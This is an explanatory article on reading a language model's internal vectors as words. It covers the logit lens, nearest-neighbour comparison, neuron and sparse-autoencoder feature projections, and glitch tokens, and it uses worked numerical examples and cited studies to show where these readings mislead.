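# The logit lens and nearest-neighbour comparison: reading a language model's internal vectors as words, and where the readings mislead

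## How a language model turns vectors into words

A language model is a computer program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In between, it computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. To find out what a model has computed partway through, a person has to translate such a vector into something readable. The two methods that need the least computation translate it into words. The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the computation and applies the step that the model normally uses only at the end, when it scores its possible outputs. Nearest-neighbour comparison searches a collection of vectors whose origins are known for the ones closest to the vector being studied. How far these translations can be trusted is an open question, and following the arguments about it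 requires knowing how a model gets from text to output and what it means for two vectors to be close.

### From the prompt to the last layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. A transformer works on tokens. A token can be a whole word or a smaller piece of one (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The words in the prompt "The capital of France is" are all common, so a typical model receives five tokens, one per word.

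The model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The token's row is its starting vector. Older models then add a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models typically bring position in later, inside the layers. In these models, "France" starts from the same vector in every text.

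Each layer now does two things. Its attention block moves information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones or from a token to itself, and its feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites what was there before. Each computes a vector of the same size and adds it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + fₗ

Here xₗ is the vector that enters layer l at some position, aₗ is what attention adds and fₗ is what the feed-forward block adds. Such a vector, at one layer and one token position, is called an activation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to, but that does no processing itself. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, so the vector that leaves its last layer is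 the starting vector plus 192 additions.

The model predicts the sixth token from the vector at the last position, which began as "is". At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the identity of that token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The information that makes "Paris" likely has to reach this position as the model runs through its layers, partly through attention to "capital" and "France". Researchers hope to read from the intermediate activations at which layer this information arrives and in what form.

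Researchers cannot read a vector by looking at its entries one at a time. Elhage and colleagues observe that, setting normalisation aside, one could rotate the residual stream and every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. On this view, an individual entry of an activation has no meaning of its own. Rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, which is why the logit lens and nearest-neighbour comparison both work by comparing one vector with others.

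### From the last vector to a probability

Before scoring its possible outputs, the model rescales the final activation in a step called the final normalisation. RMSNorm, the simpler variant, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned shift at the end. The model then uses a second table, the unembedding matrix, which also holds one vector per token. For each token, the model multiplies the normalised vector by the token's vector entry by entry and sums the products to get the token's logit, or raw score.

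The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "Paris" scored 15, "Lyon" 12 and "the" 11. Softmax would give them probabilities of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 percent. Adding ten to all three scores would not change these percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

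Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as one contribution from the starting vector plus one from every attention and feed-forward block. When the model also normalises the vector, this holds only if we treat the rescaling factor as fixed. Writing the logit this way makes it natural to check which tokens would have the highest logits if the sum stopped early, which is what the logit lens does.

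### What "close" means

The multiply-and-sum operation behind a logit is the dot product:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

It is large when two vectors point in similar directions, and it also grows with their lengths. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself:

‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Dividing the lengths out leaves the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle alone and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions):

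cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Dot product, cosine similarity and distance can rank the same two tokens differently. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) and the token vectors are (3, 4) and (1, 0). The dot product ranks (3, 4) first, with 6 against 2. Cosine similarity ranks (1, 0) first, with 1 against 0.6. Distance also ranks (1, 0) first, since it is 1 away from the activation and (3, 4) is about 4.1 away. If all token vectors had the same length, the three rankings would agree.

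In practice, the lengths differ systematically. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots the length of each token's vector against the token's frequency in English text for OLMo-1B, a small open model, early in its training. In the unembedding matrix, length rose with frequency up to about ten thousand occurrences, then fell for the most frequent tokens. A ranking by dot product may therefore partly reflect how common each token is, and not only the direction of the activation.

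### One table or two

Some models use a single matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. Lopardo and colleagues list GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters among them, while Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models keep two separate matrices. Models in the same family can differ, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 as sharing one matrix. Sharing saves memory, which benefits small models most. In the smallest Pythia model, which does not share, the two matrices make up more than 73 percent of all parameters.

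A token's input and output vectors need not be alike when a model keeps a separate table for each. Elhage and colleagues explain why using a transformer with no layers, in which the starting vector goes straight to the unembedding matrix. The best such a model can do is reproduce how often one token follows another. The input vector of "Barack" should therefore score highly against the output vector of "Obama", but it need not score highly against the output vector of "Barack".

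In a version of OLMo-1B with separate input and output tables, Lopardo and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.012 between a token's two vectors, which puts them almost at right angles. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one table to the other, the similarity was only 0.574. *Representational Capacity* (2026) likewise found the two vectors largely at right angles in several models with separate tables. A single shared table is a compromise that is closer to the output table than to the input table. When Lopardo and colleagues fitted each table of the two-table model to the single table of its sibling, the output table matched at 0.719 and the input table at 0.525. The developers trained the two models on different versions of the data, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the output table was also the closer match in a second pair, GPT-Neo and Pythia. In a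 model with two tables, "the closest token" to an activation is undefined until one specifies which table to search.

### Three questions about one vector

Suppose the activation above "is", halfway up the model, lies close to the output vector of "Paris". Saying that the activation represents Paris can mean several things.

Saying that a vector represents "Paris" may mean only that a person can read the word off it. A vector's surface representation is the content a person can read by comparing the vector directly with token vectors or other stored vectors, without training anything or intervening in the model. The logit lens and nearest-neighbour comparison reveal only this surface representation.

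What information the vector contains is a different question, with a much looser standard, since even a letter in cipher contains its message. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a model computes for words in context contain just as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The more interesting question is therefore usually how easily the information can be extracted. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the difficulties with probes. For example, a probe may memorise its training examples, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe and says little about the model. One control is to train the same probe on randomly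 assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Belinkov notes that methods that learn no new parameters avoid some of these problems, which is an advantage of the logit lens and nearest-neighbour comparison apart from the little compute they need. Ferrando and colleagues suggest regarding the unembedding matrix as a ready-made probe whose classes are the tokens, though training fitted it only to the last layer.

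To test whether the model uses the information, researchers carry out an intervention, in which they change an activation while the model is processing a text and observe how the output changes. For instance, they could replace the activation above "is" with the one from "The capital of Italy is" and see whether the model then predicts "Rome" instead of "Paris". Some philosophers would not call something a "representation" if it failed this sort of test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require that the system use the information to perform its task. Something can be called a "surface representation" without meeting this requirement.

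Containing and using do come apart, even in very small models. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, yet deleting the directions the probe had found cost the model no accuracy at all. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points. (Further tests suggested that the depth directions do feed into the attention computation, so "unneeded" describes them better than "unused".)

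Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a far larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split its activations into thousands of features and ranked these by how strongly a truth probe weighted them, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1 percent for random ones. The difference was smaller on held-out statements, at 12 percent against 8.5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the models' answers, although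 probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

The logit lens and nearest-neighbour search address only what can be read off a model's vectors, and the reasons for beginning with them are mostly practical. A probe needs a set of labelled examples and a property chosen in advance, and an intervention needs a hypothesis about what to change. The logit lens needs a copy of the model and one extra matrix multiplication, while a neighbour search needs a table of vectors, and the model already contains at least one. Neither requires training or hand-made labels, a reading takes seconds, and it can turn up words that nobody thought to look for. Northeastern University's course page *Week 1* gives the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for which successive logit-lens readings run from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet".

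Reading such a sequence as a record of the model's reasoning assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the logit lens produces uninterpretable readings in earlier layers. Both methods also return a ranked list of words for any vector of the right size, even one made of random numbers, so the appearance of words is not evidence that they describe anything in the model.

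## The logit lens, step by step

The logit lens skips every layer after the one being studied, so it lists the tokens the model would give the highest probability if it stopped at that layer.

### The formula

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the method from the structure of the residual stream. Let h be the activation at some layer and position, and let F₁ to Fₖ be what the k remaining layers go on to add to it, counting each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks together. The model's actual output probabilities are

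softmax(W_U · norm(h + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ))

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Setting all the F terms to zero leaves the logit lens:

softmax(W_U · norm(h))

After the last layer there are no F terms left, so the lens gives exactly the model's output. At earlier layers the formula describes a computation that the model never carries out, because it replaces what the remaining layers add with zero. Belrose and colleagues consider zero a rather arbitrary choice. They report that the lens gives reasonable readings for GPT-2 but poor ones for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model.

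### A toy model with three tokens

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the", with the output vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each token's logit is then the matching entry of the normalised activation. (Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors cannot all be at right angles.) The prompt is "The capital of France is", and the activation at the last position is (0.5, 0.5, 2) after an early layer, (2, 2, 1) after the second-to-last layer and (4, 1, 0.5) after the last.

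For the early activation, the squares of the entries are 0.25, 0.25 and 4. Their mean is 1.5, and its square root is 1.22. Dividing the entries by 1.22 gives the logits 0.41, 0.41 and 1.63. Softmax exponentiates these to 1.50, 1.50 and 5.12 and divides each by their sum, 8.13. The other two rows of the table are calculated the same way.

| Activation | Root mean square | Logits | Paris | Rome | the |
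|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 2) | 1.22 | 0.41, 0.41, 1.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 1.73 | 1.15, 1.15, 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| (4, 1, 0.5) | 2.40 | 1.67, 0.42, 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

From top to bottom, the table seems to show the model's prediction changing from a common word, to two capital cities with about equal scores, to the correct capital. But only the last row shows the model's output.

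### Reading one layer's contribution

The last layer changed the activation from (2, 2, 1) to (4, 1, 0.5), so it added (2, −1, −0.5). A researcher can divide this update by 2.40, the number by which the model divides the final activation, and send it through the unembedding matrix by itself to get (0.83, −0.42, −0.21). The update therefore raised the logit of "Paris" by 0.83 and lowered those of "Rome" and "the" by 0.42 and 0.21. Since softmax exponentiates logits, adding to a logit multiplies the token's weight, here by 2.30 for "Paris", 0.66 for "Rome" and 0.81 for "the". The odds of "Paris" against "Rome" went from even to about 3.5 to 1.

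Dividing the update by its own root mean square, 1.32, would give (1.51, −0.76, −0.38). The tokens would rank the same, but every contribution would be 1.8 times too large. Normalising an update on its own can therefore show which tokens a component favours, but not how strongly it favoured them in a given text.

The same arithmetic works for smaller parts of the model. An attention block's output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head moves certain information between positions, and we can project its output separately. Zhang and colleagues recount how researchers used this method to identify "name mover" heads in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The projected outputs of these heads raised the score of the correct name, such as "Mary", while those of "negative name mover" heads lowered it.

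For a component in the last layer, this accounting is complete once the scale is fixed. A component in an earlier layer also affects the output in a second way, because its update is part of the input to later layers and changes what they add. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the direct and indirect effects and points out that the logit lens captures only the direct one.

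### The 2020 study of GPT-2

The method's name comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before the post. Nostalgebraist worked with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. He reasoned that GPT-2's single shared matrix translates between vectors and tokens at both ends of the model, and wanted to know whether it also gave sensible results in the middle.

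His main example was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. He drew a grid with one column per token position and one row per layer, skipping every other intermediate layer, and printed the token with the highest logit in each cell. After "We train GPT-3, an", early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the grid showed "million" and then, in the later layers, a comma. The correct continuation was "billion". The final row is the model's output, so the readings converge on the model's prediction even when it is wrong.

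A grid of top tokens shows only the token ranked first, so nostalgebraist made a second set of plots of how the model's final top token ranked at each earlier layer. That token had usually risen close to the top by the middle of the network, even where another token still ranked above it.

He also compared whole distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the final distribution over tokens and q is the one read at some layer, then

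KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

The value is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when q assigns little probability to tokens that are likely under p. In the toy model, with natural logarithms, it falls from 0.62 at the early layer to 0.15 at the next and 0 at the last. Exchanging p and q changes the result, from 0.62 to 0.65 for the early layer, so the value is not a distance. In GPT-2, the divergence from the final output mostly shrank smoothly from layer to layer.

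nostalgebraist described a general progression in these plots. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, which the remaining layers refined. He added that some of these phases were sometimes missing.

He was most surprised by how quickly the input token disappeared from the readings. Read through the lens, the starting vector at each position gives roughly the input token itself, as one would expect with a shared matrix. After a single layer, the reading was already closer to the model's final output than to the input. He concluded at first that GPT-2 immediately converts its input into something like a prediction instead of keeping it.

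Readers of the post objected that he had compared each layer only with the output. KL divergence is not a distance, so a layer's closeness to the output is little guide to how far it has moved from the input. He then plotted the divergence from the input and the rank of the input token at each layer, and added a correction to the post. There was still a sudden change after the first layer, but it was much smaller than the first plots had suggested. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high out of 50,257. How well a token kept its rank also depended on context, since the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed quite differently across the layers.

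In one example relevant to both versions of the claim, he gave GPT-2 a short text in which the phrase "when people say" occurs twice, the first time followed by "plasma", and looked at what the model predicted after the second. It correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last layers. To copy the word, the model must have kept the earlier "plasma" in some form. The later plots showed that the word remained unusually visible at the position where it first occurred. He guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so the model can copy them later, but he also gave a counterexample. The pieces "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract were not well preserved, although they too were appearing for the first time.

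A model could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer and still produce exactly the same output, but the lens would then return nonsense. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. The first is the residual connection: each layer adds to its input, so the coordinates stay the same by default. The second is weight decay, a common training technique that penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours many small changes over one large one. If a single layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each make a change of 0.1, the total penalty is only 0.1. He did not test this explanation, and he noticed a problem with it. If the vectors change gradually within one set of coordinates, the early readings should resemble the input, but he had found that they mostly did not.

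His evidence is a handful of passages that he examined by eye, and he did not count how often the progression occurred. He called the method a lens because it is one way of extracting information from activations, and he expected the activations to hold other information that token scores cannot show.

### What the user has to choose

The formula leaves several decisions to the person applying it, and some of them change the readout.

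One choice is whether to apply the learned factors of the final normalisation. The formula above includes them, but nostalgebraist rescaled his activations and read them before applying these factors. In the toy model, suppose the learned factor is 0.5 for the first entry and 1 for the other two. The activation (2, 2, 1), which gave a tie between "Paris" and "Rome", now gives "Rome" 47 percent and "Paris" 26 percent. Two people who apply "the logit lens" to the same activation may therefore report different top tokens.

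Another choice is the position. A transformer computes a prediction after every token of the prompt, so one can apply the lens anywhere in the text. At the last position, the readout concerns the token the model is about to produce. At an earlier position, it concerns a token already in the prompt, and readers often look there instead for information the model has computed about the words so far. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for non-experts that shows the lens as a grid of layers and positions. In one of its examples, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the layer 20 readout above "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, although neither word would normally come next.

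That example also shows why a single top token may not be enough. A grid that printed only the top token would show "France", and anyone checking whether the model had reached "Paris" would conclude that it had not. In the PatchLens tool, clicking on a cell opens the ranked list. But the more tokens a reader looks at, the more likely she is to find one that fits her expectations.

According to Lincroft and colleagues, researchers usually show one number per cell: a probability, a rank, or the entropy, which measures how widely the distribution is spread. A probability shows how strongly the readout favours a token, but it is nearly useless far from the top, because the token in fortieth place can never have more than 2.5 percent. A rank would show that a token had climbed from place 20,000 to place 40, but not how far first place was ahead of second. In the second row of the toy table, for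 example, "Paris" is tied for first place with a probability of only 0.39.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Lincroft and colleagues found that the lens works best when the continuation is a single, predictable token. Many names take several tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large open model, needs four for "Colosseum". In a workshop held before they built the tool, thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the lens on Llama-3.1-8B. One gave the model a list of pairs, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:", and found that "steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the beginning of "copilot". The student was looking for gender stereotypes and had apparently found one, but did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this reading.

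### Reading neurons

The lens accepts any vector of the right size, including vectors that belong to the model itself and not to its processing of a particular text. A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, and in the basic design each neuron has an input vector and an output vector. The model takes the dot product of the incoming activation with the input vector and passes it through a simple non-linear function. This gives a number m, the neuron's strength on the current text. The block then adds up all the output vectors v, each multiplied by its strength:

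f = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Projecting a neuron's output vector v through the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token. Multiplying v by a positive strength m multiplies every score by m and leaves their order unchanged, so a researcher can rank the tokens the neuron promotes without running the model.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether such rankings match what neurons respond to. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. For each neuron, they found the training passage that activated it most strongly and checked whether the next token in that passage was also the top token of the neuron's output vector. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the agreement rose quickly, to 3.5 percent. This is low, but the test was strict, because it used only one passage and one token per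 neuron. With a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, random guessing would have succeeded 0.0004 percent of the time. Some neurons were very consistent. One neuron in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92 percent of the fifty passages that activated it most strongly, as in "owing in large part".

Geva and colleagues suggest that the readout fails in the lower layers because those layers may not use the same coordinates as the output. They also found that one neuron's readout is a poor guide to what the whole block does. A typical text activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top token of the block's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

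A test that requires an exact match with the next word misses neurons that promote a whole category of words. For *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had graduate students examine the thirty highest-scoring tokens for each of 280 neurons, 160 from the 16-layer model and 120 from the small version of GPT-2. The students looked for themes shared by at least four of the tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi", and another's consisted of "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words.

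People can find themes in almost anything, so the study also included random vectors with the same statistics as the real ones. In the 16-layer model, the students assigned 55.1 percent of the real neurons' top tokens to a theme, against 22.7 percent for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 percent. The random vectors' themes in the 16-layer model were all lists of names, with none semantic or syntactic. In GPT-2, semantic themes covered 4 percent of the random vectors' tokens, against 24.9 percent for the real ones. The lens was less informative about the summed output of a whole feed-forward block than about individual neurons. When the researchers projected that sum and excluded themes that consisted of punctuation and function words, the coverage was only 19.7 percent in the 16-layer model and 11.8 percent in GPT-2, lower than for random vectors.

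Even a real neuron's list often mixes several themes. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes a way to separate them. The method starts from kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values in a distribution lie very far from the rest. A neuron that promotes one clear concept should give very high scores to a few tokens and unremarkable scores to the rest, and so have high kurtosis. The paper tested this in two 7-billion-parameter models, using neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of randomly chosen neurons in one model and 95 percent in the other.

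The method turns a neuron's weight vector step by step to raise the kurtosis of its token scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens that stand out, so that the next search finds new ones, and repeats this fifty times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. To check them, they gave a language model each channel's top tokens and the passages that matched it best, and had it write a description. The model then wrote texts that fitted the description and texts that did not. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly. On neurons from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, between 46 and 71 percent of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17 to 25 percent by chance. On Gemma, the researchers also tried a much simpler procedure: they took the top tokens of the ordinary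 projection, masked them and took the next ones. This did no better than chance, so reading further down a neuron's list apparently can't replace separating its themes first.

### Reading sparse-autoencoder features

Neurons mix themes partly because models seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers train a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, often containing tens of thousands of entries. Each entry is a feature. Like a neuron, a feature has an input vector (the encoder vector), which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and an output vector (the decoder vector), which goes into the sum. Someone therefore has to train the autoencoder before the logit lens can be applied to its features.

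Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the lens to the decoder vectors of features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For a typical feature, most token scores formed a bell curve, with a few outliers at the high end. These high-scoring tokens often shared a theme, such as statistics, but the lowest-scoring tokens rarely made sense. Websites that catalogue features, such as Neuronpedia, show both ends of the distribution. Neuronpedia labels them "positive logits" and "negative logits" (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

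Bloom and Lin mainly argue that a feature's top tokens can mislead, and that the shape of the whole distribution of token scores helps. Some features had distributions with two humps. These features raised the scores of roughly half the vocabulary and lowered the rest, dividing tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter. A list of the top ten tokens would not reveal this division. Bloom and Lin therefore borrowed a test from biology that measures whether a set of tokens chosen in advance, such as all tokens in capitals, ranks unusually high or low for a feature. The top tokens of feature 89 suggested that it promoted two-letter capitals after a space, but the test indicated that it promoted capitalised text in general.

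The test misled Bloom and Lin too, by flagging feature 2896 as promoting boys' names. On closer inspection, the feature also promoted titles such as "Mr", suppressed words associated with women, and often responded to punctuation after "he" or "his", so it seemed to concern gender more than names. They did not count how common each type of feature is, and they studied only one layer in detail.

Researchers now use these projections to label features automatically. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave a feature's projected tokens to a language model, which wrote a description of it. They compared four versions of the projection on 140 features from three models, pairing the encoder or decoder vector with the embedding or unembedding matrix, and chose the decoder vector with the unembedding matrix. Liu and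 Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that dropping the embedding matrix loses information, at least in models whose embedding and unembedding matrices are separate.

Liu and Deng measured how many features have a coherent readout. They counted a readout as coherent if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if the feature's scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma-2, which uses the same table for input and output tokens, about a quarter of the features passed on average, with more passing in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate tables, almost none passed in the early layers and more than half did in the last. When they instead compared Llama's encoder vectors with the embedding matrix, many early features matched input tokens, but almost none did after the first third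 of the model. An early feature in Llama may look meaningless through the logit lens because the lens uses the output table instead of the input table.

The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by taking the median feature of one layer, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the thresholds. Their spelling criterion is also narrow, because it favours a feature that promotes "http" and "HTTPS" over one that promotes "trumpet" and "saxophone".

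They then checked the readings against the model's behaviour. For 100 passing features per layer, they took the text on which the feature was strongest, removed the feature from the activation and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, the change was larger than for a non-passing feature of matched size. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits across the tests, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. The effects would presumably be smaller on texts where the features respond more weakly.

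## Nearest-neighbour comparison, step by step

The logit lens is a special case of a more general procedure. Liu and Deng changed one setting of that procedure by comparing Llama's feature vectors with the embedding matrix instead of the unembedding matrix.

### The procedure

A neighbour search needs a reference set, which is a list of vectors that each carry a label a person can read. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, describe the search in three steps:

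1. Compute a score f(h, r) between the activation h and every reference vector r.
2. Keep the k reference vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return their labels.

If the references are the unembedding vectors, the labels are the tokens and f is the dot product, the result is the logit lens's ranking, except that the learned factors in the lens's final normalisation can reorder tokens. Softmax preserves the order, and so does dividing h by its root mean square, because this multiplies every dot product by the same positive number. Multiplying an entry of h by a learned factor has the same effect on a dot product as multiplying that entry of the reference vector, so a logit lens with learned factors is equivalent to a search among unembedding vectors whose entries have been multiplied by those factors.

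### Three measures, three answers

Take the activation h = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and a reference set of three token vectors.

| Token | Vector | Length | Dot product with h | Cosine similarity to h | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (3, 3, 3) | 5.2 | 15 | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| Paris | (1, 0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| France | (2, 0, 2) | 2.8 | 8 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

The dot product picks "the", cosine similarity picks "Paris" and distance picks "France".

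The dot product favours long reference vectors. The vector for "the" points slightly away from h but is more than three times as long as the one for "Paris". This is appropriate for predicting the model's output, because the model computes its logits in the same way and gives a token with a long vector a higher score. It is a drawback when the goal is to find which token the activation resembles.

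Cosine similarity ignores length and is highest for the reference vector whose entries are in the most similar proportions to those of h. The vector for "Paris" is exactly half of h, so its cosine is 1. But a vector close to zero still has a direction, so it can rank as high as any other, even though it may have received almost no training.

Distance favours references that match h in both direction and length. Its square is

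‖h − r‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(h · r)

The first term is the same for every reference, so the ranking depends on the dot product and on a penalty for long reference vectors. "France" comes first because it matches h in two entries and differs by 1 in the other. The distance ranking also depends on the length of h. Doubling h to (4, 2, 4) leaves the other two rankings unchanged, but the distances become 1.7 for "the", 3.5 for "France" and 4.5 for "Paris". As h grows longer, the penalty matters less, and distance ranks the references in nearly the same order as the dot product.

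Real activations do differ this much in length. In models that process both images and text, Krojer and colleagues found that activations at image positions were often ten to a hundred times longer than those at text positions. They searched using cosine similarity.

### The embedding matrix as a reference set

Apart from the unembedding matrix, the easiest reference set to obtain is the model's own input table. In such a table, nearby vectors often belong to tokens with related meanings. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, used the k-means algorithm to group the 50,257 token vectors of GPT-2 and a related open model, GPT-J. K-means starts with a number of randomly placed centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Many of the groups contained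 tokens with related meanings, and different random starts produced similar groups.

Searching the same kind of table with an activation gives more mixed results. Krojer and colleagues tried it on pieces of images inside vision-language models. In one built on Llama-3-8B, the three closest input tokens to one piece were "Gold", "gold" and "white", and for another they were "white", "White" and "allied". In a model built on OLMo-7B, one list was "him", "men" and "Boys". Some of these neighbours differ only in capitalisation, and others belong to the same topic. A list of five neighbours can contain fewer than five ideas because the vocabulary contains several versions of many words. The vocabulary also contains a lot of program code. For a piece of an image whose closest captions mentioned a chimney, a building and a roof, a model built on Qwen2-7B returned ".isRequired" as one of its three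 closest input tokens.

For text, the input table is a natural match only for activations from the model's earliest layers. Krojer and colleagues compared activations at text positions with the starting vectors of the same tokens and found that the cosine similarity had often dropped below 0.4 by layer 4.

### How odd neighbours exposed glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins tried to check what their groups of tokens had in common by looking up the token closest to the centre of each group. They kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", instead of the typical members they expected. These strings had no apparent connection to the groups and usually did not belong to them.

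They found that in GPT-J and the small GPT-2, these tokens lay closest to the average of all token vectors. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 away from the average, while the typical token was 1.00 away. Their earlier guess, that these tokens had the shortest vectors, was wrong.

A token near the overall average can easily be the closest one to the centre of a group it does not belong to. Suppose a group's centre lies 0.5 from the overall average, and all its tokens lie 1 from the overall average. The tokens are then typically √(1² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 from their own centre, because they differ from one another in hundreds of dimensions and the centre averages these differences out. A token at the overall average is only 0.5 from that centre. It can be the nearest token to many centres, although k-means assigns it to just one group.

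In a technical follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported the opposite pattern in the largest GPT-2 model. Its odd tokens were among the farthest from the average, at a distance of about 3.3 compared with a mean of 1.84, and the closest tokens were ordinary ones such as " It" and " There". When they listed the neighbours of single tokens by cosine similarity, the odd tokens appeared in the lists for almost any token they tried, which is typical of hubs.

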